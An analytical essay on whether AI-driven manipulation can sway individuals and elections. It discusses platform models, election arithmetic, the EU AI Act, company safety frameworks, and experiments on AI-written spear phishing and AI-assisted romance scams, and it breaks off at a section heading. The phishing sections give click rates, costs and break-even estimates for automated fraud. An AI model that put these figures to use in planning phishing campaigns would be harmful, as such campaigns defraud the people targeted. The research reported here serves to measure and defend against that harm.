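Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that a hypernudge is better understood as a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback. Personalisation alone is not enough. In his example, school districts texted American students reminders about their financial aid applications, tailored to how far each student had got. The texts were personal, but a short script could produce them, and they changed only at set intervals. Mills distinguishes hypernudges from such texts by how quickly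 the system reacts and how many sources of information it uses.

Google Maps is a benign example because the driver chooses the destination, but Yeung worries about systems whose designers choose the goal. A search engine, for example, can rank results to increase its owner's advertising revenue, and users rarely look past the first page or two. She considers hypernudges extraordinarily powerful and doubts that asking users for consent resolves the problem. She explains how such a system could gain influence over time, but measuring that influence is a matter for the field trials.

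### When better data helps users and when it harms them

In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model to find out when a company would profit more from using what it learns about its users to mislead them than to serve them better. In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good, and worth 1 per period, or bad, and worth nothing. The user cannot tell which at first, but a bad product usually disappoints eventually.

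Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something about them hides how bad they are for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues mention mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ periods on average. Before AI, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can work this out from the behaviour of similar users, and the user does not realise that it can.

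An example with simple numbers shows why the duration of gloss matters. Suppose that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones are glossy. The platform charges whatever the user expects the product to be worth, which is 0.50 at the start. The user's confidence rises as long as no bad news arrives. If gloss never wore off, good products and glossy ones would both go on without bad news for ever, so the user's estimate that the product is good would approach

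0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The price would rise from 0.50 towards 0.67. A platform without AI offers whichever product the user thinks best, and switches when bad news arrives. A platform with AI knows that a product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good, and that a glossy product is certainly bad but will never disappoint the user. Both sell at the same rising price, but the product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being exposed as bad and losing its price. The platform therefore pushes the glossy product because it is the safer source of income, and the user pays a rising price for a worthless product.

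If gloss wears off almost at once, every glossy product will soon be exposed, so the platform does better to steer users away from them. Users then get a good product two times in three instead of one time in two. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users gain on average when gloss fades fast enough and lose when it lasts long enough, while the platform's profit rises in both cases. Their proof doesn't settle whether users gain or lose in between.

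A larger choice of products can make the harm worse. In the example, a quarter of all products are glossy, so a platform with five products has a 76% chance of having at least one glossy product to push, and a platform with 20 has a more than 99% chance. The proof that more choice can worsen the harm assumes that gloss lasts a long time and that the products look about equally good to the user.

The manipulation depends on users not knowing what the platform knows. If they understood this, they could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and the platform could no longer exploit its information. But telling people may not be enough. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), political advertisements tailored to people's personalities kept their advantage even when pop-ups warned people about the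 tailoring. This is only indirect evidence about the model, because political advertisements are not products that people try out over time. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work on the model, raises another difficulty, which is that regulators would need access to the platform's detailed information to tell helpful uses from harmful ones.

The model shows that a platform can exploit people without identifying which of them are gullible. The platform only needs to know which products will keep looking good to people like them, which it learns by observing a very large number of customers. The model contains no data, so it cannot show how common long-lived gloss is.

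### The dispute over how far data can already steer people

Some people think that platforms and governments can already use behavioural data to steer people's thoughts far more powerfully than this. One writer argued this in posts from 2023 and 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. According to *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, platforms can record how fast each person scrolls past each post, and perhaps their eye movements and facial expressions. They can compare millions of people, find out which posts shift any outcome they can measure, and show more of those. The writer gave a 95% chance that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies had used methods about this powerful to steer opinion on Covid or the war in Ukraine.

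The post's examples are mostly hypothetical, and the writer says so. In one, American intelligence agencies use an algorithm to discover which posts reduce draft dodging among Ukrainian men. When a reader of a related post asked for evidence that anyone was secretly collecting facial data through webcams on this scale, the writer had none but pointed to the incentives for doing it.

Another reader objected that targeted advertising still misses constantly, although companies have every reason to make it work. YouTube, for example, had not worked out that this reader wasn't a Christian. The writer replied that platforms learn to make their targeting look clumsy because uncannily accurate advertisements frighten users away, and that the companies and intelligence agencies with the best data would keep their abilities secret. This reply makes the theory very hard to test, since both accurate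 and inaccurate advertisements would count as evidence for it. The writer did concede that such methods are much less reliable than the software security flaws that hackers exploit.

The objection about advertising does not refute the theory, though, because a platform can shift a group's average behavior even when it is wrong about almost everyone in the group. In the beauty campaign, matching may have raised sales by half, even though more than 99.98% of the women who saw a matched advertisement bought nothing. Still, shifting an average by a few dozen purchases per million is very far from controlling what people think.

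How much large-scale data helps a controller depends largely on what the controller can measure. A platform receives data on clicks and purchases within seconds and in huge numbers, so it can quickly learn what increases them. Beliefs and loyalties are much harder to measure. To find the posts that reduce draft dodging, an agency would have to know what each man had read and whether he later reported for duty. If 5% of men dodged the draft and the better of two posts lowered that by 0.1 percentage points, the agency would need these records for about 760,000 men per post.

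## When small effects on many people cancel out and when they decide an outcome

The last two premises of the bounded-reach argument are that manipulation has only a small effect on each person and that rival influences offset one another. Small effects can still add up to a large one, depending mainly on how many controllers there are and whether they push in the same direction.

### A hundred campaigns or one controller

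Suppose that 100 campaigns try to influence an election between two candidates, and that each can move the gap between the candidates by 0.1 percentage points (pp). If each campaign picks its candidate independently, as if by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel. They seldom cancel completely, because 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time. When n campaigns each move the gap by e in a random direction, the typical net effect is

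e × √n

which here is 0.1 × √100 = 1 pp. "Typical" means the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread. The net effect would be larger than 1 pp in about 27% of such elections and larger than 2 pp in about 4%. If one controller ran all 100 campaigns for the same candidate, nothing would cancel, and the net effect would be

e × n

or 0.1 × 100 = 10 pp.

The table keeps the total persuasive power at 10 pp and divides it equally among different numbers of independent controllers.

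| Independent controllers | Effect of each | Typical net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 pp | 10 pp |
| 4 | 2.5 pp | 5 pp |
| 100 | 0.1 pp | 1 pp |
| 10,000 | 0.001 pp | 0.1 pp |

Offsetting protects an election best when very many people each have a little influence and decide independently how to use it. Ten thousand bots with one controller don't decide independently, so they belong in the top row.

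Campaigns can also favour the same candidate without a common controller. If a scandal leads 60 of the 100 campaigns to back one candidate, the other 40 offset 40 of them, and the remaining 20 move the gap by 2 percentage points. But if every campaign provokes a rival of equal strength, the effects cancel more fully than they would by chance.

### When effects do not simply add

These sums are right only if each campaign has the same effect whatever the others do, which is unlikely if they all compete for the same few undecided people. Suppose only 4% of voters are open to switching to the controller's candidate. Each switch changes the gap by two votes, so a campaign that moves the gap by 0.1 pp has switched 0.05% of all voters, or one in 80 of those open to it. If each further campaign wins over one in 80 of those who remain, 100 campaigns move the gap by 5.7 pp instead of 10 pp. Even if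 everyone open to switching did so, the gap would move by only 8 pp.

Voters may also stop reading. A hundred texts for the same candidate could annoy people whom five texts would have won over.

Repetition might have the opposite effect, however. A claim can seem more credible when it appears to come from many unconnected people, which gives a controller a reason to run many accounts instead of one. People who have changed their minds may also persuade their friends. Trials that compare one message with none cannot show which of these effects is larger, so 10 percentage points is only a rough guide to what 100 coordinated campaigns could do.

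### How few switches a close election needs

In an election with 5 million voters and a margin of 1%, the winner gets 2,525,000 votes and the loser 2,475,000. If 25,000 of the winner's supporters switch, the candidates tie, and one more switch changes the result. Those 25,000 people are 0.5% of all voters, or about 1% of the winner's supporters. A controller who could only persuade the winner's supporters to stay at home would need to persuade just over 50,000.

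The success rate that a controller needs depends on how many of the winner's supporters the messages reach.

| Winner's supporters reached | Share of them who must switch |
|---|---|
| All 2,525,000 | About 1% |
| Half | About 2% |
| One in five | About 5% |
| One in 50 | About 50% |

Someone who reaches only 50,500 people has to persuade half of them, which would take extraordinary skill, while a system that reaches everyone needs to persuade only 1 person in 100. Experiments and field trials of political messages give some idea of which rates are realistic.

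Most elections are not this close, so a small effect usually does not change who wins, but it sometimes can. Suppose the winner's lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 percentage points. Moving the gap by 1 point against the winner would change the result in one election in ten, and moving it by 0.1 points would change it in one in 100. Even with the smaller effect, a controller who interfered in 100 elections would change the result of one on average.

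### Benn and Lazar on stochastic manipulation

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar introduced the term "stochastic manipulation" in a paper about systems that analyse people's data and target them with advertisements, search results and recommendations to shape their behaviour. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Suppose that each of 2.5 million people independently has a 1% chance of switching their vote. About 25,000 of them will switch, and there is a 95% chance that the actual number will be within about 300 of that figure. Whoever controls the system can therefore predict the total almost exactly without knowing which people will switch.

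Benn and Lazar think manipulating someone is wrong for two reasons. It undermines the person's autonomy by subordinating their will to someone else's, and it disrespects them by treating them as an inferior. Benn and Lazar consider manipulation more serious when it succeeds more often and when it leaves people with a much worse option than they would otherwise have chosen.

By these standards, online advertising does little wrong to each person. It rarely changes what any one person does, and the choices it does change are mostly minor. Even a changed vote does the voter almost no personal harm, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. But Benn and Lazar think people are seriously wronged when long exposure to misinformation has shifted their whole view of the world.

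### Whether a low chance of success makes the wrong smaller

Benn and Lazar go further and argue that the low chance of success itself makes the wrong less serious, even to the people whom the manipulation does sway. They use a reductio, an argument that assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives something absurd. In a simplified version, a manipulator tries to influence three people:

- Beth, with a high chance of success, and succeeds.
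- Carl, with a low chance of success, and succeeds.
- Dana, with the same low chance, and fails.

Suppose the manipulator wrongs Carl as seriously as Beth. Benn and Lazar add the premise that a long shot is not much less wrong when it fails than when it succeeds, so the manipulator wrongs Dana almost as seriously as Carl. Dana, who was never swayed, would then have nearly as strong a complaint as Beth. Since this is implausible, they conclude that the wrong to Carl must be much less serious than the wrong to Beth.

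The argument depends on the premise about Carl and Dana, which is hard to reconcile with Benn and Lazar's account of manipulation. They say the damage to a person's autonomy doesn't depend on how likely the attempt was to succeed. Of the two, only Carl has suffered that damage. If the damage is a large part of the wrong, Carl's complaint is much stronger than Dana's, and the absurd conclusion no longer follows. The table shows two ways of scoring the three cases, using invented numbers for damage to autonomy plus disrespect.

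| | If autonomy matters more | If disrespect matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Beth (likely to succeed, did) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Carl (unlikely to succeed, did) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Dana (unlikely to succeed, didn't) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Dana's complaint is far weaker than Beth's in both columns, which fits common sense. But the manipulator wrongs Carl only slightly in the second column, where disrespect makes up most of the wrong. The reductio therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, because it relies on a premise that anyone who prefers the first column would reject.

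A low chance of swaying each person probably also does not make manipulation much less disrespectful when the manipulator makes millions of attempts. Someone who sends a misleading message to 2.5 million people, expecting it to sway 25,000 of them, is uncertain only about which people it will sway.

Benn and Lazar's view that each person suffers only a slight wrong can hold for votes and small purchases, because each person has little at stake. It doesn't extend to mass fraud, where a scam that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts can still take a victim's life savings.

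### Power over a population, and the suspicion it creates

Benn and Lazar's main objection to stochastic manipulation is that it gives a few people power over a whole population. This helps explain why 100 independent campaigns are less troubling than one controller. An accidental imbalance among the campaigns might change the winner of a close election, but nobody would have chosen that result. A controller who can move the gap by 10 percentage points can choose the winner. The objection applies even if the controller's candidate would have won anyway, because everyone else still depends on how the controller uses that power.

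Power of this kind can grow without making any individual worse off. Benn and Lazar give the example of Amazon, which marks some products with a badge for Prime, its subscription service. The badge may help each shopper, but every purchase it prompts also helps concentrate retail in one company and drive out competitors. Adding up individual shoppers' losses would miss this harm, and might even show a gain.

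The strength of the objection depends on how much influence controllers have, which is hard for outsiders to find out. Benn and Lazar compare this to a town where something in the water may be affecting people's minds, and the only company able to test the water won't publish the results. They think this ignorance is itself objectionable. But it doesn't show that the influence is large, and they accept that targeted advertising has little effect on most individuals.

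Benn and Lazar also argue that believing others are being manipulated can in itself damage democratic debate. People tend to think that advertising works on others but not on themselves. To show where this could lead, Benn and Lazar use the example of Cylons, science-fiction robots that look exactly like humans and that a central controller can reprogram at any time. If citizens suspected that some of their neighbours were Cylons, they would have little reason to argue with those neighbours or respect their votes. The suspicion would do harm even if there were far fewer Cylons than people feared.

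Distrust caused by fear of manipulation does not cancel out. Two equal and opposite campaigns may leave the vote unchanged while giving both sides a reason to think their opponents have been brainwashed. Exaggerated claims of influence can have the same effect, including those Cambridge Analytica made to win clients and those its critics made to raise the alarm. Benn and Lazar support this point more by reasoning than by measurement, so it is hard to say how much distrust comes from fear of manipulation rather than other causes.

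The worst online manipulation may come from people who find their audience with the help of automated systems. Recommendation software promotes whatever holds attention, and skilled manipulators produce content that holds the attention of the people most open to it. The software may affect most users only slightly while leading a few to someone who can do them serious harm.

### Why an elite might want a divided public

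The calculations so far assume that a controller wants a particular side to win. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) considers a ruling elite that can pay to change public opinion, and works out which division of opinion would suit it best. In each period the elite wants one of two policies and needs majority support to enact it. Which policy it wants depends on circumstances that change at random, so it knows only the probability that it will want each one in future. Enacting the policy it wants is worth H to the elite. Changing the share of the public that supports a policy by x costs c(x), which rises faster than x, so a shift of 20 percentage points costs more than twice as much as a shift of 10.

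Kunievsky defines a society as most polarised when opinion is evenly split and least polarised when everyone agrees. An elite that doesn't know which policy it will want next year benefits from an even split, because a small shift in opinion can then produce a majority for either policy.

Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite and that shifting public support by x costs 25x². A shift of 10 points costs 0.25 and a shift of 20 points costs 1, so the elite would never pay for a larger one. The policy that the elite wants has 60% support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the other policy next year. If it waits, its expected cost is 0.125, a 50% chance of paying 0.25. If it reduces support to 56.7% now, it pays 0.028 this year and expects to pay 0.056 next year, a total of about 0.083. The elite therefore expects to spend less if it weakens support for its current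 policy now.

The next table shows what happens if persuasion costs a quarter as much, so that the elite is willing to pay for shifts of up to 40 points.

| Support for the elite's current policy | Elite's choice at the original cost | Elite's choice at a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Reduce it to 56.7% | Reduce it to 56.7% |
| 85% | Leave it alone | Reduce it to 73.3% |

At the original cost of persuasion, an 85% majority is too large for the elite ever to overturn, so the elite has no reason to prepare for it. When persuasion is cheaper, overturning the majority becomes worthwhile, and the elite starts to divide a society it would otherwise have left in agreement.

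The 60% case shows a limit to Kunievsky's proof that lower costs lead to larger steps towards an even split. The proof assumes that today's step becomes cheaper while the value of the future stays the same. If persuasion becomes permanently cheaper, next year's shift will be cheaper too, so the elite has less reason to prepare for it now. In this example the two effects cancel exactly. Kunievsky's computer solutions include both effects over a long period, and in them elites intervene from a much wider range of starting points as costs fall.

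The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The elite's wishes change.** A party that always wanted the same policy would have no use for a public that it could easily tip the other way.
- **Large shifts cost disproportionately more.** If cost were simply proportional to the size of the shift, an elite that already had a majority would do better to wait, since it might never need the other one. Kunievsky argues that a few people are much easier to persuade than a whole society. That is plausible even when messages are almost free, because the people who remain unpersuaded are harder to move.
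- **Opinion stays where the elite puts it.** In reality, a scandal or a recession could easily turn a 50% share into a minority. An elite that expected such shocks would want a safety margin, which would weaken the pull towards an even split.
- **Persuasion works.** The model assumes that the elite can buy any division of opinion at some price, and it contains no data on whether anyone can.

Kunievsky's measure also leaves out hostility between groups. A country split evenly over a minor tax change counts as fully polarised, even if nobody is angry about it.

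Adding a rival elite with opposite wishes can reverse the result. The two elites take turns in power, and only the one in power can change opinion. The rival can tip an even split just as cheaply, so the ruling elite may prefer to build a majority that is too expensive for the rival to overturn. At the original cost in the example, the rival would pay for a shift of at most 20 points, so a 70% majority is just safe. At a quarter of that cost, the majority must reach 90% to be safe. If costs fell below 4x², less than a sixth of the original, even unanimous support would be worth overturning. Similarly, in the computer solutions, elites often keep society in agreement to shut out their rivals when persuasion is expensive, but when it is cheap they can't, and opinion moves towards an even split.

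### When access is wide and rivals push back

In Kunievsky's model, rivals never campaign at the same time, so they can undo each other's work only afterwards. Most real campaigns run at the same time. If two sides are equally good at persuading the same voters, their effects on the result cancel out, however powerful their tools become. This is the best argument that cheap AI need not put elections at risk. It suggests that wide access is safer than restricting persuasive AI to a few organisations, because one side cannot offset a tool that only the other side has.

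Cheap AI may also make rivals more evenly matched, because it helps small groups more than it helps states that could always afford to hire propagandists. If the weaker side gains more, its campaigns will offset more of the stronger side's influence than before.

But any remaining imbalance matters more as persuasion grows more powerful. Suppose one side has 60% of the total persuasive power and the other has 40%, leaving 20% of the total after offsetting. If the total effect is 2 percentage points, the net effect is 0.4 points. If better tools raise the total to 10 points and the shares stay the same, the net effect is 2 points. Wide access therefore protects an election only if it shrinks the gap between the sides' shares by at least the same factor as it increases the total.

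Access to a language model is also easier to equalise than access to an audience. Suppose 50 campaigns support each candidate, each campaign adds 0.1 pp to its candidate's margin, and all of them use the same platform. Their effects cancel exactly. If the platform's software shows one side's messages to 10% more people, and each campaign's effect grows in proportion to its audience, that side's total rises from 5 pp to 5.5 pp. That 0.5 pp difference would overturn a lead of just under 25,000 votes among 5 million voters. The platform would be acting as a controller even though every campaign had the same AI, whether or not anyone at the platform intended it.

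Some influence meets little opposition. A company lobbying for a favourable rule may care about it far more than the millions of people who would each lose a few dollars, so nobody pays for the opposing campaign. Rivals also can't answer messages they never see, such as a private conversation between a voter and a chatbot, or respond in time to a false story released the night before the vote.

Mass persuasion does harm even when opposing campaigns cancel out exactly. Both sides have to keep spending to avoid falling behind, and voters face twice as much manipulation as they would from one campaign alone. If each campaign mainly stirs up its own supporters, the result may not change, but the two camps can end up further apart.

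### How Article 5 of the EU AI Act counts harm

Rules against manipulation have to set a threshold for harm, and many start from harm to an individual. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Its first ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, when three conditions are met. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people, another person or a group of persons.

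Because it mentions groups, the law may cover harm spread across many people. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that help courts interpret the law, adds that harm can accumulate over time. But neither passage makes clear whether many small losses to different people together count as significant harm to a group.

A mass fraud that takes $2,000 from each of a thousand people would fit fairly easily under the ban, because many of the victims suffer significant harm individually. If an AI system instead tricked ten million people out of $5 each, it would take $50 million in total, but a lawyer would have to argue that the group had suffered significant harm even though no member had.

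The election case is harder still. If deceptive messages switch 25,001 votes, none of those voters has lost much, and the harm falls on everyone who lives under the resulting government. The recital describes significant harm mainly as harm to physical and psychological health and financial interests, so a court would have to interpret the term unusually broadly to include a distorted election. The requirement of appreciable impairment could also be hard to meet, since a message that leaves 99 people in 100 unmoved may not seem to impair anyone's judgement much.

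Article 5's second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It can apply when a system exploits a vulnerable group, but it requires harm to a person and does not mention harm to a group. Dispersed harm is therefore harder to bring under this ban than under the first.

### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds for persuasion

AI companies also set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas where new abilities could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.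 In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. The blogger found this explanation unconvincing.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to manipulation as a risk in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. The framework defines tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. OpenAI (2026) still called the older framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

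The Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A fraud that took $100 from each of ten million people would reach $1 billion only if the thefts counted as one incident. A manipulated election might cause no deaths or direct financial losses. It could still qualify because the definition uses the word "including", but the framework sets no numerical threshold for manipulation.

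OpenAI prefers to monitor for manipulation after release instead of testing for it beforehand. This makes some sense for dispersed harm, because a single persuasive message may look harmless until someone notices that the same controller has sent a million of them. But a company can monitor only its own services, not models that people download and run on their own computers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this threshold exploratory as well. Version 3.1 of the framework dates from April 2026 and, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, was still the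 newest edition in late September.

Google also tests for manipulation before release. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI that tries to steer them, with or without explicit instructions to manipulate, or to a comparison condition without AI. The researchers then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model against the manipulation threshold.

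It is unclear how Google's threshold would apply to small effects. A model that changed the votes of 1% of the people it talked to would not substantially change most people's behaviour, but it could substantially change an election. The framework does not specify whether "substantially" refers to individuals or to the population, or how much harm counts as severe. Google has a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm, though none for manipulation.

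In its safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google counts damage to democracy among the possible harms of manipulation, so it looks beyond deaths and financial losses. Google still focuses on harmful outcomes, though. If Benn and Lazar are right that the main wrong is a few people's power over a population, this approach would miss that wrong until someone used the power and caused damage.

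Google recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation threshold, reasoning that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. That is reasonable for a gradual shift in public opinion, because rival campaigns and journalists have time to respond. But an election has a fixed date, and a campaign that switches 25,001 votes in the final week only has to go unanswered until the polls close.

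## Experiments on deceiving individuals by email and chat

AI helps fraudsters reach more victims only if it deceives people nearly as well as human fraudsters do, or costs so little that a lower success rate does not matter. Researchers have tested this with phishing emails and with a week of online chat. They could not ethically take anyone's money, so they counted how often people clicked links or did small favours.

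### Automated spear phishing against 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Participants stated where they studied or worked and in what field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that a server would record their clicks. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

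| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Human experts | One invitation to join research projects, written by the researchers to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A different email for each person, based on public information about them | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers where needed | 56% |

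The AI found accurate and useful information about 88% of the people it researched, and confused 4% with somebody else. The participants made the research easier by describing themselves when they signed up.

The gap between the generic emails and the others is too large to be luck. The tie between AI and human experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%, so either method could be better by 25 percentage points. The two also did different jobs, because the experts sent everyone in their group the same email while the AI tailored each one. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake made the link run on over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference could easily be chance, but the mistake makes the human benchmark even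 less precise.

Some participants may never have opened their email. Only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, either by clicking or by claiming their gift card or donation within a week. The click rates among people who read the emails were therefore probably higher.

To compare the labour involved, the researchers did the AI's work themselves for four targets. They needed about 34 minutes per target, roughly two-thirds of it for research. That time costs nearly $20 at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, while the software did the job for about four cents, making it almost 500 times cheaper.

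### How many targets an automated campaign needs

Heiding and colleagues also estimated when such a campaign would make money. Their model gives the profit per email as

m × p × q − w × t − C

Here m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the share of people who click and q is the share of clicks that lead to a payment. The costs are the wage w, the time t that a person spends on each email, and the running cost C. If the tool costs F to build, the number of targets needed to break even is

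N = F / (m × p × q − w × t − C)

The click rate in the trial was 53.8%. Each email cost five cents, four for the AI and one for sending. The researchers also allowed one minute of human time per email, at an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which brings the cost of each email to 14 cents. They estimated that building the tool took 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at an engineer's wage.

The remaining two inputs were assumptions. The $136 payoff came from an industry estimate. The researchers found no credible phishing figures for q, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. The lowest was 0.6%, for real estate, the median across industries was 2.35%, and the highest was 7.9%, for food and drink.

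At the median rate, an email brings in $1.72 on average (136 × 0.538 × 0.0235). Subtracting 14 cents leaves $1.58, and $16,120 divided by $1.58 is about 10,200.

| Clicks that lead to a payment (assumed) | Average income per email | Profit per email | Targets needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | $5.78 | $5.64 | 2,859 |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | $1.58 | 10,213 |
| 0.6% | $0.44 | $0.30 | 54,123 |

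The break-even point varies 19-fold with a number that nobody has measured, and changing the wage affects it much less. In the journal version, published in June 2026, Heiding and colleagues use a global average wage of $2.25 an hour, and the break-even points become 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860. Both versions leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the researchers think they have probably overestimated the profits.

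### Personalised phishing sent to 7,700 university staff

A much larger test used the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent one email to each of 7,741 employees and reported the results in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security, August 2026). For the personalised emails, software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found.

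| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personalised emails, as a share of emails sent rather than delivered. Czybik and colleagues can say that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate by either measure. Personalising with AI cost less than three cents per email, or about $120 for 4,010 emails, mostly for computing. A senior researcher in phishing and security wrote the other personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each.

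The near-tripling overstates the effect of personalisation, however, because the groups contained different kinds of people. The researchers found public information about only 4,010 of the employees, and everyone else received a generic email. People with public information were more likely to click on any email. Of the 547 who received a generic one, 32 (5.9%) clicked. Personalisation raised the click rate to about 1.8 times that level, and allowing for chance, the true ratio is probably between 1.25 and 2.5.

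More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. The researchers divided recipients of AI-personalised emails into three groups by profile length. Click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. With more material, the software tended to paraphrase and move away from the details that would have made an email feel personal. People with long public profiles may also be warier. They clicked on generic emails slightly less often too, but that difference could be due to chance.

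In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 American workers, who rated AI-written phishing emails that used one to four levels of detail about their jobs. With each added level, the average rating rose by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of a worker saying they would click rose by 28%. Details that fitted a person's routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion. This helps explain why a manipulator with a lot of information about someone can still write an unconvincing email. The workers knew that they were judging fake phishing, so their answers are weak evidence of how often they would click at work.

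### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

Most of the differences between the two email studies would lower the click rate in Braunschweig. Heiding's participants had volunteered and were expecting emails, and many were students or researchers who might well want the opportunities on offer. The staff in Braunschweig included administrators and technicians. They had received a warning about an upcoming phishing exercise and instructions to delete anything suspicious, and their university trains them regularly.

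The software also had a harder task there because it started with only an email address and used small models that the researchers could run on their own machines, partly for privacy. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, and knew each person's field in advance.

Generic emails drew clicks from 12% of the volunteers and about 4% of the staff. AI personalisation played no part in this threefold difference, so it gives a rough idea of how much the audience mattered. The click rates for AI-personalised emails differed about fivefold, and the weaker models used in Braunschweig may explain some of the additional difference. The senior researcher's success there with the same information also suggests that better writing would have drawn more clicks.

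BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the larger study, argues in *AI Goes Phishing* that the true effect is probably bigger, because the staff had been warned and the models were simple. That is reasonable for the click rate, but less certain for the advantage of personalised over generic email, because a warning reduces clicks on both.

If 10% of people click instead of 54%, the profit model's break-even point at the median conversion rate rises from about 10,000 targets to 90,000. With the same 10% click rate, the break-even point is about 17,000 targets at the highest conversion rate. At the lowest, the campaign never breaks even because each email costs more than it brings in. Automated phishing could still be very profitable, but the claim that it pays with fewer than 3,000 targets depends on an unusually receptive audience and the highest conversion rate.

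### The labour behind romance-investment scams

Email phishing needs only one quick action from the victim, whereas a romance-investment scam takes weeks, during which the scammer befriends or courts someone online before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of these scams between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking whom criminal groups had held in compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

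Workers start by sending large numbers of messages, such as texts made to look as if they were sent to the wrong number. They ask about each person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They screen strictly because the next stage takes so much labour. Over weeks or months, workers build trust, following scripts and playbooks. They then hand the victim to senior staff, who handle the fake investments and take the money.

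In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which are almost entirely routine text conversation. Other operations may divide the work differently, but insiders consistently said that senior specialists handled the final stage.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies from the chat history. Some groups were also testing AI-written greetings and ways for one worker to run several conversations at once. None of the insiders described a scam in which AI built trust without human workers.

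The main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. This is compatible with Squire's finding that a model can hold a scam conversation for a few cents, because her marketplace scam needs far fewer messages than weeks of courtship, and the compounds coerce their workers and charge them for living there. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as AI prices fall and police raid more compounds, since software does not require holding workers captive.

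### A week of chat with a person and an AI

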